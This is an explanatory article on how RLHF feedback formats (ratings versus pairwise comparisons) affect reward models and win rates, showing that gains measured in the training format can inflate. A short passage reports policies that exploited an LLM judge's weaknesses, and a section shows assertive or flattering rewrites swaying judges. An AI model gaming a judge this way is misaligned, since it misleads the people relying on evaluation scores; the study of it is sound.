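# Alignment gains measured in the same format as the training feedback: how they inflate and how to check them

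## Feedback formats, reward models and win rates

Developers make language models more helpful, accurate and safe largely by using judgments of their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people or other language models judge sample answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers like those judged better. A judgment can be a score for one answer, a choice between two answers, or a check against a list of criteria. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that training commonly uses choices between answers, and that the industry also widely uses the same format, with two answers shown side by side, for evaluation.

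A developer who trains a model on the question "which answer is better?" usually evaluates it on that question too. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether the gain still shows when evaluators are asked something different, such as to score each answer from 1 to 7. They paired each of two training formats with each of two evaluation formats, and several of the definitions below come from their set-up. The result matters to anyone who reads "wins 60% of comparisons" as "gives better answers".

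### From feedback to a trained policy

The policy is the language model that a developer is training or selecting, and it can already follow instructions at the start. The developer samples several of its answers to each of thousands of prompts, such as "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?", then collects feedback on them. Bansal and colleagues used Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, to generate five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. They then had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the answers, which produced 24,600 scores for single answers and 46,500 choices between two answers.

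Training needs more judgments than people can practically collect, so the developer fits a reward model to the feedback. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. The simplest way to use it is best-of-n, in which the policy draws n answers to the egg question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Bansal and colleagues used n = 64. This leaves the policy unchanged, and the choice depends only on how the reward model ranks answers to the same prompt. For best-of-n, the useful measure of agreement between two judges is therefore the within-prompt correlation, which is how well their scores agree on which answers to the same prompt are better.

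Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a learned value function predicts the score. PPO raises the probability of answers that score above the prediction, lowers the probability of those that score below it, and limits the size of each update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no value function. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Both methods commonly penalize the policy for drifting from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, and raises the probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference.

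An LLM judge, a language model instructed to rate, compare or grade answers, can also supply the rewards. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the judge either scores each of n sampled answers separately or compares them in pairs. With exhaustive pairing, each answer takes part in 2(n − 1) comparisons, and its reward is the average of its scores. Either way, the training algorithm receives one number per answer, with no record of whether the judge was asked to score answers separately or compare them. The training judge is the model that supplied those numbers, whether a reward model or an LLM judge.

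To evaluate the policy, the developer gives it new prompts and compares its answers with those of a fixed opponent. Bansal and colleagues used 553 instructions, with DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the opponent.

### One pair of answers in three formats

Here are two invented answers to the egg question. Answer A is "Ten minutes in boiling water." Answer B is "Ten minutes in boiling water. Then put the egg in cold water, so that it stops cooking." A rubric for this prompt might have three criteria: the answer gives a time (weight 5), mentions that the water should be boiling (weight 3), and explains how to stop the cooking (weight 2).

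| Format | Question to the judge | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | How good is this answer, from 1 to 7? | 6 | 6 |
| Comparison | Which answer is better, or are they equal? | loses | wins |
| Rubric score | Which of the listed criteria does this answer meet? | 0.8 | 1.0 |

A rating (also called pointwise or absolute feedback) is a score for one answer on its own. A comparison (also called pairwise or relative feedback, and in some papers a ranking) is a choice between two answers to the same prompt, sometimes with ties allowed. A rubric score is the weighted share of listed criteria that the judge finds in the answer, so answer A gets (5 + 3)/10. Rubrics used in practice are longer. Lambert reproduces a template for science questions that calls for 7 to 20 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5 and negative weights for common mistakes.

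The feedback format is how the judgment is requested, which isn't always clear from the resulting data. A five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" yields a single number, but it is a comparison because the annotator weighs two answers against each other. Conversely, the pairs in UltraFeedback, a popular training dataset, were made from ratings by matching the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a random lower-rated one.

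An answer's rating can also change when it is scored beside another answer instead of on its own. Bansal and colleagues collected 1–7 ratings for two answers side by side and compared them with ratings of the same answers given separately. The two sets of ratings disagreed about which answer was better, or whether they were equal, on 58% of 500 pairs.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated two answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities and then stated which they preferred. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when the helpfulness ratings were equal, annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases. The egg answers are a pair of this kind. A five- or seven-point scale is too coarse to record a small difference, which a direct comparison can show.

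### Two ways to fit a reward model

Ratings and comparisons call for different loss functions, the quantities that training makes as small as possible. For ratings, Bansal and colleagues rescale each score from the 1–7 range to a value a′ between 0 and 1 and minimise the squared error:

$$L_{\text{rating}} = \big(\sigma(f(x,y)) - a'\big)^2$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, f is the reward model's output, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the ratings are rescaled to the same range with (rating − 1)/6, both egg answers have the target 0.83.

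For comparisons, they drop the ties and minimise a negative log-likelihood:

$$L_{\text{comparison}} = -\log \sigma\big(g(x,y_w) - g(x,y_l)\big)$$

The reward model is now g, y_w is the preferred answer, and y_l is the other. The formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the reward model gives both egg answers the same score, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 when B's score is 2 higher than A's and rises to 2.13 when A's score is 2 higher than B's.

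For the same two answers, squared error therefore pulls the scores of A and B together, while the comparison loss pushes them apart. With the comparison loss, as Lambert points out, adding a constant to every score changes no predicted preference, so two answers that score 3 on different prompts are not necessarily equally good. A model fitted to ratings has a common scale across prompts, to the extent that the annotators used the rating scale consistently.

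The two kinds of reward model performed about equally well when Wang and colleagues trained them on the same prompts and answers and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Their best model trained on ratings reached 93.0, and their best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch reached 92.7. In early experiments, preferences derived from rating differences were comparatively poor training data for Bradley–Terry models, so they also collected direct comparisons.

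### Win rates and gains

The win rate is the share of prompts on which the policy beats the fixed opponent, with ties as half a win:

$$w = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{number of prompts}}$$

With comparisons, the judge's choice gives the result directly. Judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so when Bansal and colleagues collected comparisons from GPT-3.5-Turbo, they ran each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the preferred answer changed. With ratings, the evaluator has the policy's answer and the opponent's answer rated separately. The policy wins if its rating is higher, ties if the ratings are equal, and loses if its rating is lower. The size of the difference does not matter, so 7 against 2 counts the same as 6 against 5.

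Suppose the policy's ratings on four prompts are 6, 6, 5 and 4, and the opponent's are 5, 6, 5 and 6. The policy has one win, two ties and one loss, for a win rate of 50%. If a judge who compares the answers directly prefers the policy on both tied prompts, the win rate for the same eight answers is 75%.

A gain is the trained model's win rate or score minus the starting model's, with both measured in the same named format and against the same opponent. A policy whose win rate rises from 40% to 55% has gained 15 percentage points. Ties pull a win rate towards 50%, so a format that produces more ties than another will tend to show a smaller gain, even if the judge is equally fair in both.

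### Five things that can match

An evaluation is matched if its judgments are in the same format as the training feedback, and mismatched if they are in a different format. Format is one of five ways an evaluation can resemble the training.

- The response form is the rating, comparison or rubric score itself.
- The criteria are the qualities that the instructions tell the judge to consider. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, held them constant: their comparison prompt (A, B or tie) and their rating prompt (1 to 7) both concern how well an answer follows formatting instructions. Other studies leave more room for a shift. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the prompt for 0–100 ratings lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, while the comparison prompt opens with a general instruction to decide which response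 is better.
- The judge may be the training judge again or a reference judge, one that the developer kept out of training and uses only to evaluate. A reference judge is normally the stronger model, but its verdicts are still not the truth.
- The opponent can change the ranking of policies. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared 20 models with one another and found that their order depended on which model served as the baseline. One reason is that judges are not fully consistent. In four trios of models, between 4% and 8% of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts broke the rule that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo the share was above 20%.
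- The prompts may come from the training collection or from somewhere else entirely.

Published evaluations often change several of these at once. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) is typical. It uses UltraFeedback prompts and a Skywork reward model for training, then reports win rates on two outside benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, with GPT-4-0314 as the opponent on Arena-Hard. A drop between the training reward and such a win rate could come from the new judge, opponent or prompts as easily as from the response form.

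*GOPO* (2026) compares GRPO with a training method based on ranked rewards. It reports both a reward model's average score and a head-to-head win rate decided by GPT-5, so the judge and the response form change together. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes policies whose training judges compared answers. A separate "gold-standard" judge then compares those policies' answers with GPT-4o's, so the judge changes but the response form stays the same. That evaluation can be called "matched" in format, but the label doesn't cover the other four respects.

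### Shrinkage, order change and sign reversal

If an evaluator changes only the response form, a gain can change in three ways. The win rates below are invented, and all are against the same opponent.

| Policy | Win rate by comparison | Win rate by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 42% |
| P, trained on comparisons | 55% | 47% |
| Q, trained on ratings | 48% | 50% |
| R, trained on comparisons with other settings | 52% | 39% |

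Shrinkage means that a gain is smaller when measured in the other format. P gains 15 points by comparison but only 5 by rating. Order change means that two trained policies swap places. P is ahead of Q by comparison but behind it by rating, so a developer choosing between them would choose differently in each format. Sign reversal, the most serious of the three, means that a gain in one format is a loss in the other. R gains 12 points by comparison but ends up 3 points below its starting model by rating.

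The format interaction measures the disagreement as one policy's lead over another in the first format minus its lead in the second. P leads Q by 7 points by comparison but trails by 3 points by rating, so the interaction is 7 − (−3) = 10 points. There can also be an interaction when the order doesn't change, if P leads in both formats but by less in one of them.

The ranking of finished models can change with the evaluation format. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well models find hypotheses, ranks the same models by head-to-head comparison and by scores from 1 to 5 against a rubric. Kendall's τ between the two rankings (1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones) ranges from 0.52 to 0.82 depending on the domain, which means that 9% to 24% of model pairs change places if there are no ties. Claude Opus 4.6 is in the top two by comparison in IT operations, financial analysis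 and social science, but in none of the three by rubric score. Part of the difficulty is that rubric scores are bunched near the top of the scale, with 95% to 98% of assessments in the scientific domains at 4 or higher. *Before the Action* did not train any of these models on feedback in either format, so its rankings don't show whether the format of training feedback affects which model comes out ahead.

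## Testing two training formats with two evaluation formats

If a policy trained on comparisons shows a smaller gain when evaluated with ratings than with comparisons, its training may have favoured qualities that count for more in comparisons, or ratings may produce smaller gains for every policy. To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator needs to test both this policy and one trained on ratings in both formats.

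Bansal and colleagues published this two-by-two test at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, and their design is the one to copy. The models they used, Alpaca-7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and DaVinci-003, date from 2022 or 2023, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current systems.

### Two policies from the same answers

Both policies were trained using GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments of the same Alpaca-7B answers. The prompts for those answers came mostly from Dolly, a human-written collection, with about 1,000 from a set of language-processing tasks and 252 written by experts. Bansal and colleagues told GPT-3.5-Turbo to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness both when rating answers and when comparing them. They then fitted one reward model to the ratings and another to the comparisons. Both reward models were copies of Alpaca-7B, fine-tuned by training only a small number of added weights.

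At test time, each reward model picked the highest-scoring of 64 Alpaca answers to each prompt. The "rating-trained policy" is therefore Alpaca plus the first reward model, and the "comparison-trained policy" is Alpaca plus the second. For the starting model, the researchers picked one of the 64 answers at random.

The 553 test prompts came from four public collections: 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness set and 80 from Vicuna. Crowd workers and, separately, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged each policy against DaVinci-003 in both formats. The human results are more informative because GPT-3.5-Turbo had supplied all the training feedback. When it evaluates a policy in the training format, both the judge and the format match those used in training, whereas with crowd workers only the format does.

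The design holds the base model, test prompts, opponent and judge constant, but the two formats differed in a few other ways. There were almost twice as many comparisons as ratings, and the comparisons cost $600 to collect, while the ratings cost $150. GPT-3.5-Turbo also had instructions to think step by step before giving a rating, but to print only its choice when making a comparison. A replication could easily use the same reasoning instruction in both prompts.

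### The gains that people saw

Among human evaluators, both policies beat the starting model in both formats. Gains are in percentage points.

| Policy | Win rate by comparison | Gain by comparison | Gain by rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.9% | – | – |
| Rating-trained | 39.2% | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparison-trained | 45.1% | 11.2 | 4.3 |

The comparison-trained policy shows more than double the other policy's gain when evaluated by comparisons, but falls slightly behind it when evaluated by ratings.

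The format interaction puts a number on this. Write w for a win rate, with the training format as the first subscript and the evaluation format as the second (c for comparison, r for rating):

$$I = (w_{c,c} - w_{r,c}) - (w_{c,r} - w_{r,r})$$

Within each evaluation format, both gains are measured from the same starting model, so its win rate cancels out and the gains can stand in for the win rates:

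$$I = (11.2 - 5.3) - (4.3 - 5.0) = 5.9 - (-0.7) = 6.6 \text{ points}$$

The subtraction also rules out two uninteresting explanations, neither of which would produce an interaction. If the comparison-trained policy were better overall, perhaps because its reward model had more data, it would lead by about the same amount in both formats. If ratings lowered every gain by the same number of points, the lead would also stay the same.

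Evaluating in the same format as the training feedback inflates the gain for the comparison-trained policy but not for the rating-trained one. The comparison-trained policy gains 11.2 points when evaluated with comparisons and 4.3 with ratings. The rating-trained policy gains about the same in both formats, 5.0 points with ratings and 5.3 with comparisons.

This asymmetry has at least two possible explanations. Perhaps only training on comparisons produces gains that depend on the evaluation format. Or perhaps matching the evaluation format to the training format helps both policies equally, but gains are generally larger when measured by comparison. In the second case, the average gain is 3.6 points larger by comparison than by rating. Matching adds 3.3 points to this difference for the comparison-trained policy (3.6 + 3.3 = 6.9) and subtracts 3.3 points for the rating-trained policy (3.6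 − 3.3 = 0.3). Both explanations fit the four gains exactly, so these data can't distinguish them.

An evaluator with only the comparison-trained policy would be even worse off. They would see the drop from 11.2 to 4.3, but without a second policy they could not estimate how much of it came from matching the training and evaluation formats.

### How firm the human result is

A win rate from 553 prompts is uncertain by a few points. Its standard error, the typical size of the error from having sampled these prompts and not others, is largest when the true rate is 50% and there are no ties:

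$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{553}} = 0.0213$$

The standard error of one win rate is 2.1 points. The interaction combines four win rates, so if they were independent, its standard error would be twice as large, about 4.3 points. An interaction of 6.6 points is then about 1.5 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from roughly −2 to 15. Taken alone, the human result is therefore only suggestive.

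The four win rates are not independent, because they all use the same prompts and the same DaVinci-003 answers. When DaVinci-003 answers a prompt very well, both policies tend to lose, and subtracting their win rates cancels much of that shared effect. The true standard error is therefore probably below 4.3, but calculating it would require the results for each prompt. However, the 4.3 estimate leaves out the error from training the reward model, which would pick somewhat different answers if it were retrained from another random seed.

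The change in the policies' order is much weaker evidence than the interaction. By rating, the comparison-trained policy trails by 0.7 points, or about four prompts out of 553. The standard error of the difference between two such win rates is about 3 points if they are independent, so the 0.7-point gap could easily have gone the other way. The 5.9-point lead by comparison is about two standard errors. The human evaluation therefore supports the claim that the comparison-trained policy has a lead by comparison that doesn't appear by rating, but it doesn't establish that the rating-trained policy is better by rating.

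### Other reward models, training methods and prompts

Bansal and colleagues repeated the test with several changes. The table gives win rates against DaVinci-003 in per cent, the interaction in percentage points, and the standard error that the interaction would have if its four win rates were independent.

| Check | Rating-trained, by comparison | Comparison-trained, by comparison | Rating-trained, by rating | Comparison-trained, by rating | Interaction | Standard error |
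|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa reward models | 43.9 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 42.0 | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| RoBERTa, ratings converted to comparisons | 45.0 | 47.3 | 46.0 | 42.0 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Fine-tuning on selected answers | 42.0 | 43.3 | 44.0 | 43.0 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Open Assistant prompts only | 46.7 | 52.6 | 47.0 | 43.5 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| Vicuna prompts only | 48.6 | 54.3 | 44.3 | 38.1 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| Anthropic helpfulness prompts only | 45.1 | 48.8 | 47.0 | 46.8 | 3.9 | 8.8 |

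The first check replaced the Alpaca reward models with RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller language model of a different design, and used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. It produced the clearest reversal in the study. The comparison-trained policy was 3.4 points ahead when evaluated by comparison and 5.7 points behind when evaluated by rating. The interaction, which is the difference between these two results, was 9.1 points, a little over two standard errors. Because GPT-3.5-Turbo also gave the training feedback, this result shows the effect of changing the evaluation format while keeping the same judge.

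The two reward models also had different loss functions, which could have caused the interaction. To test this, the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons, treating the higher-rated answer as preferred, and trained a RoBERTa model on them with the comparison loss. Equal ratings give no preference, so they discarded more than half of the pairs. The interaction was still 6.3 points, so the loss function is unlikely to be the main cause. The fall from 9.1 to 6.3 is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the loss function contributed.

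The fine-tuning check is the only one in which the policy changed. The researchers took 5,000 training instructions, sampled 64 Alpaca answers to each, and had each reward model select the best one. They then fine-tuned one copy of Alpaca on the rating model's selections and another on the comparison model's. Each fine-tuned model wrote a single answer to every test prompt, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the answers.

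| Policy | Win rate by comparison | Gain | Win rate by rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.9% | – | 41.9% | – |
| Fine-tuned, rating-trained | 42.0% | 5.1 | 44.0% | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuned, comparison-trained | 43.3% | 6.4 | 43.0% | 1.1 |

Both policies show larger gains when evaluated by comparison than by rating. The rating-trained policy gains more than twice as much in the mismatched evaluation as in the matched one, the opposite of what we would expect if matching inflated gains. This difference comes from the evaluation format itself, probably in part because ratings produce more ties. The interaction between training and evaluation format is 2.3 points, only about half a standard error. As Bansal and colleagues point out, the fine-tuned policies swap ranks between evaluation formats, but the leads are only 1.3 and 1.0 points, so the swap is weak evidence that matching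 inflates gains.

This check also includes GPT-3.5-Turbo's evaluations of the starting model, which the RoBERTa check lacks. Both checks used the same judge, opponent and prompts, so their results can be combined to roughly estimate how much each RoBERTa policy gained over the starting model. The policy trained on comparisons gains about 10 points when evaluated by comparison (from 36.9 to 47.3) and almost nothing when evaluated by rating (from 41.9 to 42.0). The policy trained on ratings gains about 7 points by comparison and 6 by rating. Again, the gain from comparison training shrinks when measured in the other format and the gain from rating training does not, this time with a different judge and different reward models.

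The last three rows of the table split the main best-of-64 results by prompt collection, leaving out Koala. The paper doesn't name the judge for these results, but it was more likely GPT-3.5-Turbo than the human evaluators. The rating-trained policy's win rate was at least 45% on each of these three sets. If humans had judged them, its win rate on Koala would have had to be about 20% to bring the overall rate down to 39.2%. The interaction is positive for all three sets, but with as few as 80 prompts in a set, the estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect varies by type of prompt.

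In all six rows, the comparison-trained policy leads when evaluated by comparison and trails when evaluated by rating. This consistency makes a chance result less likely than the human data alone would suggest. But it is weaker evidence than six separate replications would be, because all the rows rely on the same GPT-3.5-Turbo feedback and the same opponent, and the first two share a comparison-trained policy.

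### Tests with newer models

No published study appears to have replicated the full two-by-two test with models from 2025 or 2026. Several newer studies have trained policies in both formats, but they either evaluated them in only one format or changed other things along with the training format.

The closest study is *Voting with the Graph*, in which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning on 1,000 user queries. In one version, the training judge, Qwen3-32B, rated each sampled answer from 1 to 10, and the rating was the reward. In another, it compared the answers to the same query, and each answer's reward was its win rate. The researchers ran each version five times and tested the trained models on three benchmarks. Arena-Hard compares answers and reports win rates as percentages. MT-Bench, which has a first and a second turn of conversation,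 and WritingBench rate answers out of 10.

| Policy | Arena-Hard (comparison) | MT-Bench, first turn (rating) | MT-Bench, second turn (rating) | WritingBench (rating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, starting model | 49.1 | 7.31 | 6.74 | 7.95 |
| Qwen3-14B, rating-trained | 48.4 | 7.93 | 7.39 | 8.12 |
| Qwen3-14B, comparison-trained | 51.6 | 7.58 | 7.10 | 8.44 |
| Qwen3-8B, starting model | 49.2 | 6.58 | 5.64 | 7.65 |
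| Qwen3-8B, rating-trained | 50.2 | 7.32 | 6.43 | 7.86 |
| Qwen3-8B, comparison-trained | 51.9 | 6.89 | 6.66 | 8.39 |

The earlier pattern holds for both model sizes on Arena-Hard, where the comparison-trained policy scores higher, and on the first turn of MT-Bench, where the rating-trained policy does. The larger rating-trained model scores slightly below its starting model on Arena-Hard, though by less than the standard deviation between runs.

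WritingBench uses ratings, yet the comparison-trained policy clearly leads on it at both sizes. If the response format decided which policy came out ahead, the two rating benchmarks should agree, and they don't. The benchmarks also differ in their prompts, criteria and judges (GPT-4.1 for Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for WritingBench). The training feedback differed in its criteria too. The rating prompt asked about safety, helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, whereas the comparison prompt put factual accuracy and adherence to the requested format first and also gave weight to engagement with the user. Any of these differences could account for the changes in order. Liu and colleagues' five runs per policy would have made a stronger test than the original if they had collected both ratings and comparisons on one of the benchmarks from one judge.

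A second study, *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), varied the training format but used only one evaluation format, so the interaction between the two can't be calculated. It trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports, with rewards based on separate scores in some versions and on comparisons in others. The model that had served as training judge also evaluated every version on Deep Research Bench, a set of long research tasks. The starting model scored 32.13. After the second pass through the training data, the policy trained on win rates from pairwise comparisons scored 50.57, while one trained with GRPO on a single overall score per answer was back at 32.14. However, another policy trained on separate scores, with a different method of combining them across criteria, reached 50.71, so the results don't show a clear advantage for comparisons.

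*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* also covers policies trained with rating judges and with comparison judges, and reports the same pattern for both. Policies trained with a judge that reasons before its verdict did well under the separate gold-standard judge, while those trained with a judge that doesn't reason exploited that judge's weaknesses. Because the paper compares these two kinds of judge, it doesn't show how changing the evaluation format would affect the results for either.

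### What the 60% disagreement consists of

The training format can matter only if ratings and comparisons sometimes favour different answers. Bansal and colleagues tested this on the training answers by turning each pair of ratings into a verdict (first answer better, second better, or equal) and checking whether it matched the direct comparison of the same pair. The verdicts differed from the comparisons on 58% of pairs when GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the feedback and 59.4% when people did, which the abstract rounds to 60%. The paper's introduction swaps the two figures.

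The formats rarely pick opposite winners, although "disagree 60% of the time" suggests that they usually do. Here are the totals for the five possible outcomes, added up from the paper's tables.

| Outcome | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) | People (500 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Tie in both formats | 27.7% | 13.3% |
| Same choice in both formats | 14.3% | 27.3% |
| Tie by rating, choice by comparison | 29.7% | 27.5% |
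| Choice by rating, tie by comparison | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| Opposite choices | 8.9% | 14.2% |

In most disagreements between the formats, one gives a tie and the other a choice. These make up 49.1% of all pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 45.0% for people, and each shifts the win-rate total by half a prompt. Opposite choices shift it by a whole prompt, but they make up only 8.9% of pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 14.2% for people.

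The ties have different causes. Ties by rating are common because GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most answers a 5 or a 6. When comparing two answers, people could select "Equally Good/Bad", which the form told them to use sparingly. GPT-3.5-Turbo had no such option. 47.1% of its comparisons were ties, all because its choice changed with the order of the answers, so a judge less sensitive to order would have produced fewer ties.

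The two formats often disagree even when neither gives a tie. In the pairs where both formats yield a choice, the choices are opposite 38% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 34% for people, compared with 50% for coin-flipping. Overall, the formats agreed 42% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 41% for people. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same shares of ties and choices would agree 38% and 33% of the time, respectively. On these answers, knowing the verdict in one format helps only a little in predicting the verdict in the other.

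Some of this disagreement is ordinary noise, since people also disagree with one another when they all use the same format. When the researchers checked one person's comparison against the majority of three others, counting half a point if only one side was a tie, agreement was 62.7%. With the same scoring, people's ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time. The two figures are not strictly equivalent, because the cross-format labels combine three people's judgments and should be steadier than one person's. Even so, much of the human disagreement between formats would probably remain if both groups had used the same format.

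The answers were also hard to tell apart. All of them came from one model, and about 80% had ratings above the midpoint of the scale. When the two formats led to the same choice, the human ratings of the two answers differed by 1.58 points on average, compared with 1.28 when the choices were opposite. Replacing the judge with GPT-4 made only a modest difference, as its choices in the two formats still disagreed on 50% of pairs.

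The conflict rate falls much further when the answers are more varied. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from many different models and balanced the set so that every score on a five-point scale was equally common. Ratings and comparisons conflicted on 28% of pairs for GPT-4o and 23% for Llama-3.1-70B, counting also as conflicts the pairs where one format gave a tie and the other picked a winner. The rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo was 24%, less than half its rate in the earlier study. Since this older judge did about as well as the newer ones, the choice of answers probably explains most of the difference. Best-of-n is closer to the harder case of less varied answers, because all of its candidates come from one model. A finer scale helped a little, with GPT-4o's conflicts falling from 28% to 24% when the scale had 100 points instead of five.

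Tied ratings can also hide real differences. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges can recognise when an answer makes appropriate use of what is known about the user. Each of its 403 pairs contains a right answer and a matched answer with a known error. Five LLM judges, rating from 1 to 5, scored the right answer higher in 63.0% of cases, the same in 35.9%, and lower in only about 1%. When the same judges compared the two answers directly, they picked the right one 89.0% of the time, but they also made more outright errors than when rating.

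Opposite choices are harder to explain by a coarse scale. Bansal and colleagues asked some annotators to explain their judgments. In one of their examples, the instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling", in 15 to 30 words. Neither response contained a blank. The first asked which of two people was better at peeling oranges. The second told a rambling story about them sharing an orange, then gave away the answer.

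Three people rated each answer on its own. They gave the first 4, 4 and 5, and the second 2, 1 and 2, mostly because it broke so many of the rules. Three other people compared the two answers, and two of them preferred the second. One thought it made more sense, and the other liked that it was a sort of riddle and found the first answer "kind of boring in comparison". Some of the disagreement may come from differences in taste between the two groups, rather than from the different tasks.

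## What ratings and comparisons each reward

Some of the disagreement between formats is systematic. A judge comparing two answers side by side easily notices differences in tone and length, even if they have nothing to do with the criterion. A judge rating one answer alone can spot a broken instruction but may not notice that a fuller answer was possible. A policy trained in one format can therefore improve in ways that barely affect its results in the other.

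### Rewriting the losing answer

Tripathi and colleagues changed the style of answers while trying to keep their content the same. They took pairs of MT-Bench answers from six older models, including GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, and had an LLM judge evaluate each pair. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge evaluated the pair again, and the researchers counted how often the rewritten answer won.

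The instructions told o3-mini not to correct any mistakes. In one example, the answer to a word problem about bus passengers is 15, when it should be 38. The assertive version repeats the error: "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal".

In a second experiment, the two answers were equally good by design. The researchers used 400 prompts, each with three formatting instructions that a program can check, such as using bullet points or including certain keywords. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three instructions, then restyled it without breaking any. The judge had to consider only the formatting instructions, so the right verdict was a tie.

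| Judge | Flips by comparison | Flips by rating | Ties by comparison, equal answers | Ties by rating, equal answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

On average, the verdict flipped in about 35% of comparisons and 9% of ratings. The larger judges did no better overall than the smaller ones, and the three styles had almost the same effect. The researchers left out GPT judges, partly because GPT models had written or edited the answers, so the results cover only two families of open models.

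These flip rates could make a large difference to a win rate. Suppose a policy wins 40% of the time in both formats, with no ties, and then becomes more assertive without improving in any other way. If it kept all its earlier wins, and 35% of its losses by comparison and 9% of its losses by rating became wins, its win rate would rise to 61% by comparison and about 45% by rating. Tripathi and colleagues showed that this gain is available, but they did not train a policy to test whether training finds it.

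The 35% may also overstate the effect of style, because some close verdicts might have flipped after any rewording. The experiment had no control in which o3-mini rephrased the answer without making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering.

The low tie rate for comparisons depends partly on how the researchers combined the judge's results from the two orders of each pair. They added the judge's probabilities for "A", "B" and "tie" across both orders, which can produce a winner even if the judge's choice changes with the order. Bansal and colleagues would have recorded a tie in that case.

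### Are ratings robust or only coarse?

Ratings could give these results even if the judge favoured assertive answers as much when rating as when comparing. If assertiveness is worth a third of a point, a judge that scores in whole numbers will often give both versions the same score. An answer rated 5 has to gain two points to beat one rated 6, whereas a slight change to one answer can flip a close comparison.

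To test whether ratings reflect real differences, Tripathi and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers that broke one, two or all three formatting instructions, then make those answers more assertive while leaving the fully compliant answer unchanged. One prompt asked for a camera advertisement in double quotes, with the word "innovative" and up to four capitalised words for emphasis. The answer that broke one instruction had no capitalised words, and its assertive version opened with "Unleash your creativity with our groundbreaking portable camera!"

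When Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B rated answers, they could tell a compliant answer from one that broke an instruction, and did so about as accurately when the worse answer was assertive. Ratings that were simply too coarse would often have tied the two. When the models compared the two answers directly, their accuracy fell sharply if the assertive answer had broken only one or two instructions. Ratings were therefore more robust here, and not only because of ties. But this test covers one style and one kind of fault, and a judge can check formatting instructions without seeing a second answer.

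Ratings often fail to distinguish between ordinary answers, even when a direct comparison favors one. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate pairs of answers for which GPT-4 had already stated a preference. On a five-point scale, each judge gave both answers the same rating in 42% to 69% of pairs. A ten-point scale produced fewer ties but more ratings that contradicted GPT-4. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, agreement with GPT-4 rose from 50% to 61% of pairs, and contradictions rose from 7% to 12%.

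Tied ratings can also hide a judge's bias. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of models that judge recorded speech, tested a judge called UniSRM on recordings with and without added silence. UniSRM gave both versions the same rating 84–86% of the time, but it showed a strong preference when comparing them, choosing the version with added silence only 7% of the time. Other biases appear in both formats. A second judge, SQ-LLM, marked down sad speech relative to neutral speech whether it was rating or comparing.

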